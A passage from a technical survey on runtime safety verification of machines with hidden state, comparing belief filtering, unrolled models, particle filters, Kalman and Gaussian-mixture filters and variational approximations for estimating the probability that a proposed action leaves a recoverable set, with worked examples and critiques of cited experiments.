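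The method avoids the exponential growth because it can optimise the choice in each copied state without listing all the combinations. In the construction with 30 pairs, it makes 30 separate choices between high and low instead of comparing a billion beliefs. However, the unrolled model grows with every reading, and each question about risk needs its own calculation. A verifier comparing several actions would have to repeat step 5 for each one. On a long run, it would also need to summarise or discard old readings.

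The researchers tested both approaches on simulated versions of three tasks: an aircraft tracking a ground vehicle while landing, a robot trying not to run out of battery, and a robot trying to avoid another robot. For each model, they generated 50 traces of up to 500 readings and stopped a trace if any answer took more than one second. The table shows how many traces each method completed. "Filtering" means tracking the extreme points. The exact solver for the unrolled model computes without rounding errors, while the numerical one improves an estimate step by step.

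| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact solver | Unrolling, numerical solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Battery, simple sensor | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Battery, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Other robot with hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
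| Other robot often out of view, smaller | 1,001 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Other robot often out of view, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Filtering completed every trace on the largest model and almost none on a model with 2,161 states, so the number of states does not explain its performance. It did well when the readings left only a few possible states and the open choices hardly affected the belief. When many states remained possible, the number of beliefs grew too fast. Filtering also had to remove beliefs that were not extreme points. Without this step, it completed no traces on the first airport model and only two on the largest.

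Unrolling was more dependable on the models where filtering failed. The numerical solver was usually fastest, averaging 0.5 seconds in total for 500 readings on the largest model, compared with 5.1 seconds for filtering and 22.4 for the exact solver. However, these averages exclude traces that timed out, and the numerical solver had trouble with improbable readings.

The experiments measured only speed. The simulator settled the open choices at random, so the traces do not show how the methods perform when another agent makes the choices that are hardest to handle. A one-second limit is also generous, because a verifier normally has to return a result within a fraction of a second.

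The trouble with improbable readings comes from the restarts. If a run matches the readings with probability one in a million, it returns to the start about a million times on average before it succeeds, and a numerical solver can take very long to converge. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, remove the restarts. A verifier only needs to find out whether the conditional risk exceeds a threshold λ, and this is true exactly when some scheduler makes

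Pr(danger and readings) − λ · Pr(readings)

greater than zero. In the example above with λ = 0.1, the value is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the risk exceeds the threshold. Time only moves forward in the unrolled model, so without restarts it has no loops, and the test takes time proportional to the model's size. If a designer wants the risk itself to within 0.001, nine such tests with different values of λ are enough. Across benchmarks that included runtime monitoring, Češka and colleagues report that their method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than restarting.

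Restarting has other uses as well. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024) applies it to readings whose exact times are uncertain.

### The cost of the recoverable set

Even a perfect belief is useful only if the verifier can determine which states are recoverable. One formula was enough for the braking car, but most machines have no such formula. A common method places a grid over the possible states and computes V_k backward, as described earlier, at every grid point.

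The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points. A drone described by position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, with three variables for each, needs 10²⁴. Even ten values per variable would require 10¹² points, and a grid that coarse may misplace the boundary of the set. The program also has to compare the available actions and average over the disturbances at every point.

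Hidden conditions such as road grip require even more computation, because each combination of them can have its own recoverable set. Ten yes-or-no conditions that affect the machine's motion can produce 1,024 different sets.

Unlike belief tracking, this work can be done before deployment, when a computer may have days to finish it. During operation the verifier only has to look up the result, as in the design of Jäger and colleagues. The advantage disappears if damage or a new obstacle changes the set during a run.

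A verifier can also avoid computing the whole set. The check Abdi and colleagues describe follows the fallback controller forward from one state, so it needs no grid. When the state is hidden, the verifier must repeat this check for every state with significant probability under the belief. Alternatively, the verifier can use a simpler set that lies entirely inside the true one. This is safe if the fallback controller can keep the machine inside the simpler set, but it causes some unnecessary interventions.

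### Tracking a belief and planning with one

The best-known negative results about POMDPs concern planning rather than tracking. Planning means choosing a policy, a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. Tracking means computing the belief after the actions and readings that have actually occurred. Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, give a formula for the belief update but point out that finding the optimal probability of reaching a target is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve the problem for every POMDP. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), even deciding whether this probability exceeds a given threshold is undecidable.

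Planning is much harder than tracking because a plan must cover every possible sequence of readings, while tracking follows only the one that occurs. With two actions and two possible readings, a five-step plan must specify an action at the start and after each sequence of up to four readings. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decisions and 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. For a fixed number of steps, a program could in principle check every plan, so undecidability arises only when the number of steps has no limit.

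The undecidability results therefore do not apply to a verifier that checks a proposed action against a recoverable set computed in advance. The monitoring problem of Junges and colleagues also differs from POMDP planning, although both involve searching for the best scheduler. In their problem, the scheduler can use the true state, and the readings have already occurred. A POMDP policy has to choose the same action in all situations that look the same and prepare for every reading that might come.

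Planning becomes relevant when a designer wants the best possible fallback controller and that controller cannot see the hidden state either. Norman and colleagues give an example in which a controller that could see the true state would always reach its target, while one limited to the observations reaches it with probability at most 0.5. A recoverable set calculated for the first controller would be far too large for the second. Norman and colleagues use a grid over beliefs to compute upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability, and in their case studies the bounds were often close together. A designer can avoid this planning by fixing the fallback rule in advance, for example to brake as hard as possible. The designer then only has to calculate how likely that rule is to keep the machine safe when it starts from each state.

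## Particle filters

A particle filter stores a sample of possible states instead of a probability for every state. Each sampled state, called a particle, is a complete guess about the machine and its surroundings, such as a car 41 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 19.6 metres per second on an icy road. If 449 of 1,000 equally weighted particles include an icy road, the estimated probability of ice is 0.449.

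A particle filter needs only a program that simulates one step of the system and a formula for the probability of each reading in a given state. The dynamics can be nonlinear and parts can break suddenly, so neither the cubic sensor nor the switching road surface needs special treatment. The particles can also form separate groups around different explanations, such as a broken steering motor and a broken wheel sensor. A single Gaussian cannot represent these separate groups. The designer can trade accuracy for speed by changing the number of particles. The typical sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many particles.

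### Propagate, weight, resample

After each action a and reading o, the simplest version of the filter does the following with its N particles:

1. Propagate: for each particle x, draw a random next state x′ from T(x′ | x, a).
2. Weight: give each particle the weight O(o | x′), the probability of the actual reading in its new state, and divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Resample: draw N new particles from the old ones, choosing each with probability equal to its weight. This copies particles that explain the reading well and removes most of the others.

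The first two steps imitate the Bayes filter, and the third concentrates computing time on plausible states. Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001) note in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* that the particles are distributed according to the exact belief only as N approaches infinity.

To check a proposed action a, the verifier replaces the sum over all states with a sum over particles:

exit(a) ≈ Σ_i w_i · Pr(next state is outside R | x_i, a),

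where w_i is the weight of particle i. If no formula gives the probability on the right, the verifier simulates the action from each particle and adds up the weights of those that end outside R. The same kind of sum can estimate other averages over the belief, including some of the barrier functions that designers use to certify whole runs.

In the earlier icy-road example, the exact exit probability after one alarm was 0.090, above the threshold of 0.05. With 1,000 particles, about 92 are on ice after the first prediction, give or take 9. The alarm then raises the estimated exit probability to between 0.084 and 0.096 in most runs, so the verdict is almost always right. With 20 particles, there is a 14 percent chance that none is on ice, in which case the verifier computes an exit probability of 0.001 and wrongly admits the action.

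### Particles for monitoring programs

*Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, 2013) uses particles as an alternative to the exact estimator of Stoller and colleagues and the stored beliefs of Bartocci and colleagues. Each particle holds a state of the program's HMM and a state of the automaton for the requirement.

The simplest particle filter gave poor results in this setting because it moves the particles before taking the new event into account, and in the learned models the most likely transitions often led to states where that event was improbable. Kalajdzic and colleagues therefore draw each new state from its distribution given both the old state and the event, and weight the particle by the probability of the event given the old state.

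In the road example, the simplest filter moves 5 percent of the particles on good road to ice at each step. A filter that first takes the alarm into account moves 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 percent of them. With 20 particles, the chance that none is on ice falls from 14 percent to 0.03 percent. Taking the observation into account this way requires summing over all possible next states, which is easy in a small HMM but often impossible with continuous states.

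When the monitor skips events, the particles move according to the HMM alone. The researchers added an extra low-overhead observation, called a peek, at the end of each gap. Their test program had five threads sharing 100 objects, and a thread had to hold an object's lock before using its protected data. A peek checks whether the thread holds the lock. If it does, the filter gives zero weight to every particle whose automaton state is inconsistent with holding it.

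The table compares the three methods on the five-state HMM that generated the test data, with a gap after every observed event. The error is the average difference, over 100 steps, between the estimated probability that the thread held the lock and the true value, 0 or 1. The particle filter's memory figure is for 150 particles. In the accuracy tests, the number of particles was chosen so that the filter took about half as long as the exact algorithm.

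| Method | Memory in bytes | Error, gaps of one event | Error, gaps of two events | Error, gaps of two events with peeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 480 | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.107 |
| Precomputed beliefs | 361,240 | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.102 |
| Particle filter | 3,380 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.082 |

The precomputed method was always the fastest, even when the particle filter used only two particles. However, the precomputed method needed about 100 times as much memory, and it requires the designer to know the possible gap lengths in advance. The extra observations from peeks more than halved the error of every method, so they mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

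Kalajdzic and colleagues conclude that the particle filter was the most accurate of the three methods. This is surprising because all three used the correct model, and no estimate based on the same observations can improve on the exact belief. The result is partly explained by the error measure, which rewards overconfidence. If the correct probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.3. With squared errors, reporting 0.7 would give the lower expected error, 0.21 compared with 0.3.

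The published algorithm also counts some probabilities twice. During a gap, it samples each unseen event from the HMM and then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of that event. If an event has probability 0.1 and its only alternative has probability 0.9, the algorithm gives the event a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012 instead of 0.1. This makes the estimates more decisive, which improves their score on the error measure, but it also makes the monitor underestimate the probability of unlikely events, which usually include violations.

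The researchers left violations out of the accuracy figures because the probability of the error state was almost always close to zero. Their results support the claims about time and memory, but they do not show that a particle filter estimates small risks well.

### Machines with continuous states and discrete modes

Particle filters are easier to justify when the exact algorithm is unavailable. Prasad Sistla, Miloš Žefran and colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) built monitors for hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities such as speed with discrete modes such as "braking" or "brake failed". UIC's *CPS Project (NSF)* describes their example, a train with many cars. When the train goes too fast, every car is supposed to brake, but each brake fails with probability 0.1. Cars with failed brakes push or pull on the others, and if the force on a coupling gets too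 large, the train breaks apart.

The monitor combines the model of the train with an automaton for the requirement, as Wilcox did, and uses particles to estimate the probability that the requirement still holds. The group judges a monitor by its acceptance accuracy, which is low when it raises many false alarms, and its rejection accuracy, which is low when it misses many violations. A monitor needs both, since one that always raised an alarm would never miss a violation. UIC reports that the monitors were effective on several examples but gives no error rates.

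A large number of modes causes difficulties for particle filters too. Ten cars have 1,024 combinations of working and failed brakes. The probability that three particular brakes fail and the other seven work is 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ = 0.00048, so a filter with 1,000 particles has on average about half a particle for that combination. *Efficient Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, from the same project, describes this shortage of particles as a particular challenge. The usual response is to add particles, which takes more time, but the group instead simplified the filter by using regularities that arise because the parts change mode at different times.

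*Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a later monitor from the group that needs only a simulator and no explicit probabilities. Its particles have no weights. In the standard version of this method, the filter simulates a step and keeps the particle if the simulated reading matches the real one. Improbable readings take many simulations to match. If a reading has probability 0.001, the filter needs about 1,000 simulations for each particle it keeps. The group tested the monitor in simulation and on a mobile robot.

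### How many samples a small risk needs

Suppose the verifier draws N independent states from the exact belief and simulates the proposed action from each, and no simulation leaves the recoverable set. If the exit probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exit probability is therefore below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples to certify a risk below 0.001 and about three million for a risk below one in a million.

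If simulating one particle takes a microsecond, 3,000 particles take 3 milliseconds and 3 million take 3 seconds on one processor, which is far longer than a control period. The simulation takes longer still if the verifier must also simulate the fallback controller from each particle to check whether the new state is recoverable. Cairoli and colleagues (2025) cite the large number of simulated runs as a reason to replace such sampling with learned monitors.

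Even 3,000 samples are often too few for a threshold of 0.001. If the true exit probability is 0.0005, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one sample exits. A single exit raises the upper bound to about 0.0016, so the verifier blocks an action that it should admit.

Larger thresholds are much easier to check. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the true exit probability is 0.03. A verifier that simply compares the observed fraction of exits with the threshold wrongly blocks the action about 8 percent of the time with 100 independent samples, and almost never with 1,000. The number of particles needed therefore depends on the decision as well as the system. Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier observe in *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs* that researchers had paid little attention to using particle filters in decision making.

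These figures assume independent samples, which a particle filter does not provide. Resampling copies some particles several times, and the copies' descendants share any property that has not changed since, such as an old fault. If 3,000 particles descend from 100 earlier ones, they contain at most as much information about such a property as 100 samples, and the upper bound after no exits is closer to 0.03 than to 0.001. Random motion makes the copies differ again in position and speed, so less information is lost about those quantities. The bound of 3/N is therefore optimistic, by an amount that depends on the system.

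### Faults that no particle carries

Suppose a motor has a permanent hidden defect with probability 0.001, and the filter starts with 1,000 particles. The chance that no particle represents a defective motor is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. If none does, resampling cannot add one because it only copies existing particles, and the propagation step never turns a healthy motor into one that was defective from the start.

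At first, the belief is wrong by only 0.001, and the exit probability is wrong by no more than that. The error grows as evidence of the defect arrives. If each new reading is ten times as likely with the defect as without it, the exact probability of a defect rises to 0.5 after three readings and 0.99 after five, while the filter's estimate stays at zero.

Resampling can also remove all the particles that carry a defect. Suppose the filter resamples after each of the first ten readings, and the readings give no evidence about the defect. The exact probability of the defect stays at 0.001, but the chance that no particle carries it rises from 37 to about 85 percent. Kalajdzic and colleagues reduce such losses by resampling only after a peek, before a gap, or when the weights are very uneven. They measure unevenness by the effective number of particles, 1/Σ_i w_i², which is N if all weights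 are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight.

Faults that can begin during operation are less of a problem. If a part fails with probability 0.0001 per step, a filter with 1,000 particles moves one into the failed state about once every ten steps, so it can detect the fault, but possibly too late.

One remedy is rejuvenation, which restores variety among the particles. *Risk-Sensitive Particle Filters for Mitigating Sample Impoverishment* (Orguner and Gustafsson, 2008) describes jittering as a well-known version, in which the filter adds small random changes to the particles so that copies separate. Jittering helps with continuous quantities, but it makes the belief less certain than it should be. A random change of 0.02 per step in the estimated road grip adds up to a typical spread of 0.2 over 100 steps if no readings correct it.

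Jittering cannot turn a particle with a sound motor into one with a defective motor. For discrete faults, the filter can insert new particles with the fault, but these need a weight. Giving them a total weight of 0.001, the fault's initial probability, would ignore all the evidence since the start. The correct weight depends on how probable the past readings would be if the motor were defective, so the filter has to store those readings and reprocess them. A cautious designer could instead choose a larger weight and accept more unnecessary interventions.

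### Sampling dangerous states more often

Thrun and colleagues remove the cause of the shortage by making dangerous states more common among the particles. They give each state x a positive risk value r(x) and draw particles in proportion to r(x) times the belief. To do this, they change the weighting step to

w = O(o | x′) · r(x′) / r(x).

If r is 100 for a defective motor and 1 for a sound one, about 91 of 1,000 initial particles, rather than one, have the defect, and the chance that none has it is negligible. To calculate an exit probability, the verifier must divide each particle's weight by r to undo the bias. The 91 defective particles then count as 0.91 and the other 909 as 909, which gives the correct defect probability of 0.001. The typical sampling error is about a tenth of this value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 particles for the same accuracy.

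Thrun and colleagues tested the method on data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where it had to stay out of certain parts of a crowded dining room. They simulated suddenly moving the robot to an unknown place and counted the steps until the filter found the robot's position. In three high-risk locations, the average fell from 120 to 89 steps, from 301 to 203 and from 63 to 53. A simple planner that relied on the most likely position entered forbidden areas 57 times on average, down from 96.

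In a second test, one wheel of a simulated rover got stuck, and later a gear broke on another wheel. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive one made almost none with 1,000. The researchers had tuned the costs by hand for this test. Both tests also used the most likely state, so they show that the risk-sensitive filter finds dangerous states sooner, but not that it gives accurate exit probabilities.

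The method adds little computation time during operation, but the designer has to supply r. Thrun and colleagues derive it from the expected future cost of losing track of each state, which requires a calculation over the whole state space much like the one for the recoverable set. Extra particles for known dangers also leave fewer for everything else, so if the designer overlooks a fault and gives it a low risk value, the filter is more likely to miss it than an ordinary particle filter is.

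### Weight collapse

Weighting can fail when a machine has many precise sensors. Suppose each component of the state has its own sensor, and each reading rules out half of the particles independently of the others. About one particle in 1,000 survives a single update with ten components, and about one in a billion survives with 30. In practice, the readings reduce weights instead of setting them to zero, but one particle still ends up with nearly all the weight. Resampling then fills the set with copies of that particle, so the filter's estimate shows almost no uncertainty even though the particle was only the best of a poor selection.

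Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, prove for a Gaussian model that the largest weight tends to one as the dimension grows, unless the number of particles grows exponentially with it. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) gives an example in which the state's components are independent Gaussians with variance one, and a noisy sensor measures each component separately. With 200 components, the filter needs at least 10¹¹ particles. Storing that many at eight bytes per number would take 160 terabytes.

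A Kalman filter would solve this example exactly, without particles, but the same effect occurs in nonlinear systems that have no exact solution. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* finds that the required number of particles grows exponentially with the variance of the readings' log-likelihood, so a large number of state variables does not cause collapse by itself. Components that no sensor measures add nothing to this variance unless they affect a measured one. A car with a dozen state variables and a few noisy sensors may therefore be manageable, but more accurate sensors can make the filter worse if the number of particles stays the same.

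A designer can estimate the required number of particles in advance. *Exploring practical estimates of the ensemble size necessary for particle filters* shows that a covariance matrix is enough to calculate this estimate for linear Gaussian systems. In tests on a small system, the theory remained useful when the dynamics were nonlinear.

The main remedy, called Rao-Blackwellisation, is to sample only part of the state and calculate the rest exactly. For the car on a road that switches between dry and wet, a particle filter can sample 1,000 sequences of road conditions and run a Kalman filter for each, so position and speed don't need sampling. UIC reports using this combination for the train to get higher accuracy with fewer particles.

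Dividing the state the opposite way helps with rare faults. Each particle can hold a sampled position and speed together with an exact probability for every mode. Every particle then includes a probability for a defect with prior probability 0.001, which removes the 37 percent chance of missing it. Kalajdzic and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Blom and Bloem that worked significantly better than a standard particle filter.

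Both versions need more computation per particle. The first needs matrix calculations for every particle, and it is exact only if the continuous part is linear and Gaussian once the modes are known. It still samples the modes, so it can miss a rare fault. The second requires a probability for every combination of modes in every particle.

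## Gaussian and variational beliefs

A Gaussian belief consists of a mean μ, which gives the best estimate of each state variable, and a covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance of each estimate and the correlations between their errors. For n state variables, there are n means and n(n+1)/2 variances and covariances. That is 90 numbers for a drone with 12 state variables, whereas a grid with ten values per variable needs 10¹² points. Each update takes a few small matrix calculations and no random sampling. The probability of a rare event can also be calculated from a formula, while a particle filter needs about 3,000 samples to certify a risk below 0.001.

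### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter applies to linear systems. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, where u is the action, and the reading is Cx + v. The disturbances w and v have covariances Q and R. The filter repeats three operations:

1. Predict: μ⁻ = Aμ + Bu and Σ⁻ = AΣAᵀ + Q.
2. Compute the gain, which sets how strongly the reading corrects the prediction: K = Σ⁻Cᵀ(CΣ⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹.
3. Correct: μ′ = μ⁻ + K(y − Cμ⁻) and Σ′ = (I − KC)Σ⁻, where y is the actual reading.

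For example, a car approaches an obstacle at a known speed of 20 metres per second. The belief about the distance between them has mean 50 metres and variance 3. Half a second later the predicted distance is 40 metres, and random disturbances have raised the variance to 4. A distance sensor with noise variance 12 now reads 44 metres. The gain is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, so the new mean is 41 metres and the new variance is 3.

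The filter is exact for linear systems with Gaussian noise, provided that the initial belief is also Gaussian and the matrices are correct. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, also assume that the disturbances are independent and have mean zero.

Under these conditions the variance does not depend on the readings, so a designer can compute it in advance. This is a weakness when the model is wrong. If the sensor had read 70 metres, 7.5 standard deviations from the predicted reading, the mean would have moved to 47.5 metres and the variance would still have been 3.

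Jiang, Tao and Moura (2026) point out in *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* that the filter still has the smallest mean squared error of all linear estimators when the disturbances have the covariances it assumes but are not Gaussian. Its variance is still correct on average over many runs, but it no longer determines the exit probability.

### From distance to exit probability

Suppose the recoverable set has a flat boundary, so that a state x is recoverable when aᵀx is greater than c. Let μ and Σ describe the predicted belief after the proposed action. The margin aᵀx − c is a single number, and if x is Gaussian, the margin is Gaussian too, with mean aᵀμ − c and variance aᵀΣa. The distance from the mean to the boundary, in standard deviations, is

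k = (aᵀμ − c) / √(aᵀΣa),

and the exit probability is Φ(−k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z.

In the example, the learned controller proposes to hold speed for another half second. The predicted distance then has a mean of 31 metres and a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road, so the mean is k = 6/2 = 3 standard deviations above the stopping distance, and the exit probability is 0.00135.

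Cantelli's inequality gives a bound that uses only the mean and the variance. Let D be the amount by which the margin falls short of its mean, and σ its standard deviation. If D is at least kσ, then (D + t)² is at least (kσ + t)² for any positive t. The probability of this is at most the average of (D + t)² divided by (kσ + t)², which is (σ² + t²)/(kσ + t)². Choosing t = σ/k makes this as small as possible and gives

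exit probability ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

At three standard deviations the bound is 0.1, which is 74 times the Gaussian value. It cannot be improved without further assumptions, because it is reached when the distance is 25 metres with probability 0.1 and 31.67 metres with probability 0.9. This distribution has mean 31 metres and standard deviation 2 metres, and the car has no margin left at exactly 25 metres. The table gives the distance from the boundary at which each method would admit an action.

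| Risk threshold | Standard deviations needed if Gaussian | Standard deviations needed under Cantelli |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.6 |

At a threshold of 0.001, the example car would need a margin of about 6 metres under the Gaussian assumption and 63 metres without it. The guarantee at small thresholds therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where a designer has the least data to check the assumption.

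Boundaries are often curved. If the car's speed v is uncertain, its stopping distance of v²/16 metres forms a curve in speed and distance. The tangent to this curve at 20 metres per second rises by 2.5 metres for each metre per second. Under this linear approximation, an independent speed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second increases the variance of the margin to 4 + 2.5² = 10.25 and the exit probability from 0.00135 to about 0.03. The approximation slightly understates the risk because the true stopping distance lies above the tangent at every speed except 20 metres per second.

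A flat boundary gives a guaranteed bound only if the whole unrecoverable region lies on its far side. *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the bound's accuracy then depends on which plane the designer chooses. An exact answer can require a lot of computation even for simple shapes. For circular robots and obstacles, *An Integrated Localisation, Motion Planning and Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm in Belief Space* (2021) expresses the collision probability as an infinite series.

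The calculation also takes the recoverable set as given, although a fallback controller may have to act on the same uncertain estimate. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) therefore compute a recoverable set of beliefs instead of states. They enlarge the unsafe set according to the current covariance and treat unexpected readings as the moves of an opponent with limited strength. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the safety filter treated the estimate as exact. The guarantee still assumes Gaussian errors, and it bounds the risk at each instant, not over a whole run.

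### Extended and unscented filters

Most machines are nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent at the current mean and then proceeds as before. The unscented Kalman filter chooses a few points, usually 2n + 1, that have the same mean and covariance as the belief. It applies the true function to each point and computes the mean and covariance of the results. The cubature Kalman filter does the same with a different set of points. All three filters keep only the mean and covariance of the belief.

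The tangent works well if the function is nearly straight over the range of likely states. If the car's speed is 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, the tangent gives an average stopping distance of 25 metres, close to the correct average of 25.06.

The extended and unscented Kalman filters both fail badly when the belief about a quantity x has mean 0 and variance 1 and an accurate sensor measures x². After a reading of 4, x must be close to either −2 or 2. The extended filter's gain is zero because the slope of x² is zero at the mean. The unscented filter can calculate the mean and variance of x² correctly, but its gain is also zero because x and x² are uncorrelated here. Both filters therefore keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, although the squared error is now about 4.

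### Mixtures for systems that switch modes

A weighted mixture of Gaussians can represent several peaks and still gives a closed formula for the exit probability. If component i has weight w_i and its mean lies k_i standard deviations inside the boundary, the exit probability is Σ_i w_i Φ(−k_i). Each component can have its own boundary. Suppose a car will be 55 metres from an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the road is wet with probability 0.1. If the stopping distance on a wet road is 50 metres, the mean of the wet-road component is 2.5 standard deviations inside its boundary. The dry-road risk is negligible, so the exit probability is about 0.1 × 0.0062 = 0.00062.

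Since each possible sequence of modes needs its own Gaussian, the number of components multiplies at every step, as described earlier, and the filter must delete or merge some. Merging two components with relative weights w₁ and w₂, means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ gives a Gaussian with mean w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ and variance

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)².

Merging several Gaussians into one preserves the overall mean and variance but loses the separate peaks. Merging across modes also loses the link between a position and its mode. In the wet-road example, the verifier could no longer match each position to its stopping distance. Using 50 metres throughout would make the exit probability ten times too high, and using 25 metres would make it practically zero.

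Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, made early use of mixtures to calculate the highest probability, over all control policies, that a system stays in its safe set for a whole period. Like Wilcox, they needed a joint belief that also covers the past, in this case the probability that the system is in a given state now and that all its past states were safe.

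Each update then has to cut off the part of the distribution outside the safe set, and the result is no longer Gaussian. Lesser and Oishi approximated the set's indicator function (1 inside, 0 outside) with a sum of Gaussians, so the belief stays a Gaussian mixture, but the number of components grows even faster. With two modes and ten Gaussians for the safe set, each update multiplies the number of components by 20, which would give 3.2 million after five updates. They merged similar components until at most 30 were left.

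Lesser and Oishi's example was a heater that had to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five steps, using a noisy thermometer. Approximating the safe set with 30 Gaussians instead of 10 was much more accurate but hardly changed the estimated safety probability. They suspected that merging had cancelled the benefit. The approximation also oscillated at the edges of the safe set, where a verifier most needs accuracy. Computing a policy took between 365 and 5,586 seconds, so it would have to be done before deployment. They expected the method to work only for systems with a few modes and at most two or three continuous variables.

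### Variational inference and lost modes

Variational inference turns the belief update into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, and the program searches for the member q that is closest to the true posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

where E_q is the average over states drawn from q. The program cannot compute this directly, because p contains the overall probability of the reading, which is often what makes exact inference too expensive. It instead maximises the evidence lower bound,

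E_q[log p(x, o) − log q(x)],

where p(x, o) is the joint probability of the state and the reading o, given the history. This differs from −KL(q‖p) only by log p(o), which does not depend on q, so the same q is best for both.

The measure penalises q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out part of p. Suppose the readings fit two explanations. After the proposed action, the car is either 32 metres from the obstacle, with probability 0.9, or 24 metres, with probability 0.1, and each position is accurate to 0.1 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so the exit probability is 0.1.

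The best single Gaussian under the usual objective covers only the peak at 32 metres. Its divergence from the true belief is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and its exit probability is almost zero, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly admit the action. The optimisation worked correctly, but the objective does not include the consequences of each state. Leaving out a peak with a small probability ε adds only about ε to the divergence, whether that peak is harmless or fatal.

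The error can also persist. If a sensor with a standard deviation of 4 metres reads 24 metres, the probability of the closer position rises from 0.1 to 0.45 in the exact belief, but the fitted Gaussian has such a small variance that a Kalman update moves its mean by only half a centimetre.

Minimising the reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), gives the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the true belief, here 31.2 metres and 5.76 square metres. This Gaussian puts 46 percent of its probability between 25 and 31 metres, where the car cannot be. Its exit probability is 0.005, which is still 20 times too low, so the verifier would again admit the action. Merging the two peaks in a mixture filter produces the same Gaussian.

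A family of two-component mixtures would contain the correct belief in this example, but the search can place both components on the larger peak and stop there because small changes no longer improve the objective. The designer also has to choose enough components to cover every explanation that matters.

### Noise that grows with the state

Even a belief with one peak can be wrong if the filter assumes the wrong kind of sensor noise. In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) simulated a sensor whose average error was 10 percent of the measured position, plus a small random variation. They compared the ordinary extended Kalman filter, which assumes zero average error, with a generalised version that includes the proportional error in both its predicted readings and its covariance. Both filters supplied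 a Gaussian belief to the same safety check, a belief barrier function with a risk level of 0.001.

In the first task, a controller tried to move a robot along a line to position 6, but the robot had to stay below 5. The robot's true position reached 4.96 with the generalised filter but only 4.64 with the ordinary filter, which overestimated the position and stopped the robot early. The ordinary filter's error did not lead to a violation only because the sensor read too high. With a sensor that read 10 percent too low, a robot stopped at an estimated position of 5 would really be at about 5.5.

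In the second task, a vehicle followed a winding path between two limits. About 14 percent of runs with the ordinary filter failed, and none with the generalised filter did. The ordinary filter's average tracking error was ten times that of the generalised filter, yet its stated total variance was less than half as large.

These results show how badly a wrong noise model can affect a filter, but they are weak evidence about noise that grows with the state. At position 4.5 in the second task, the sensor error averaged 0.45 and its random variation was about 0.045, so dividing each reading by 1.1 would have removed most of the error without a new filter. The simulated noise also came from the same model that the generalised filter assumes. Walia and colleagues did not test whether either filter's covariance matched its errors.

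### Does the stated uncertainty match the errors?

The standard test of whether a filter's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). It equals eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where e is the difference between the estimated and true states and Σ is the filter's stated covariance. For one variable, this is the squared error divided by the stated variance. The average NEES should equal the number of state variables (*Unscented KalmanNet*, 2026), and a higher average means the filter is overconfident. Most tests from 2026 found overconfidence, for several reasons.

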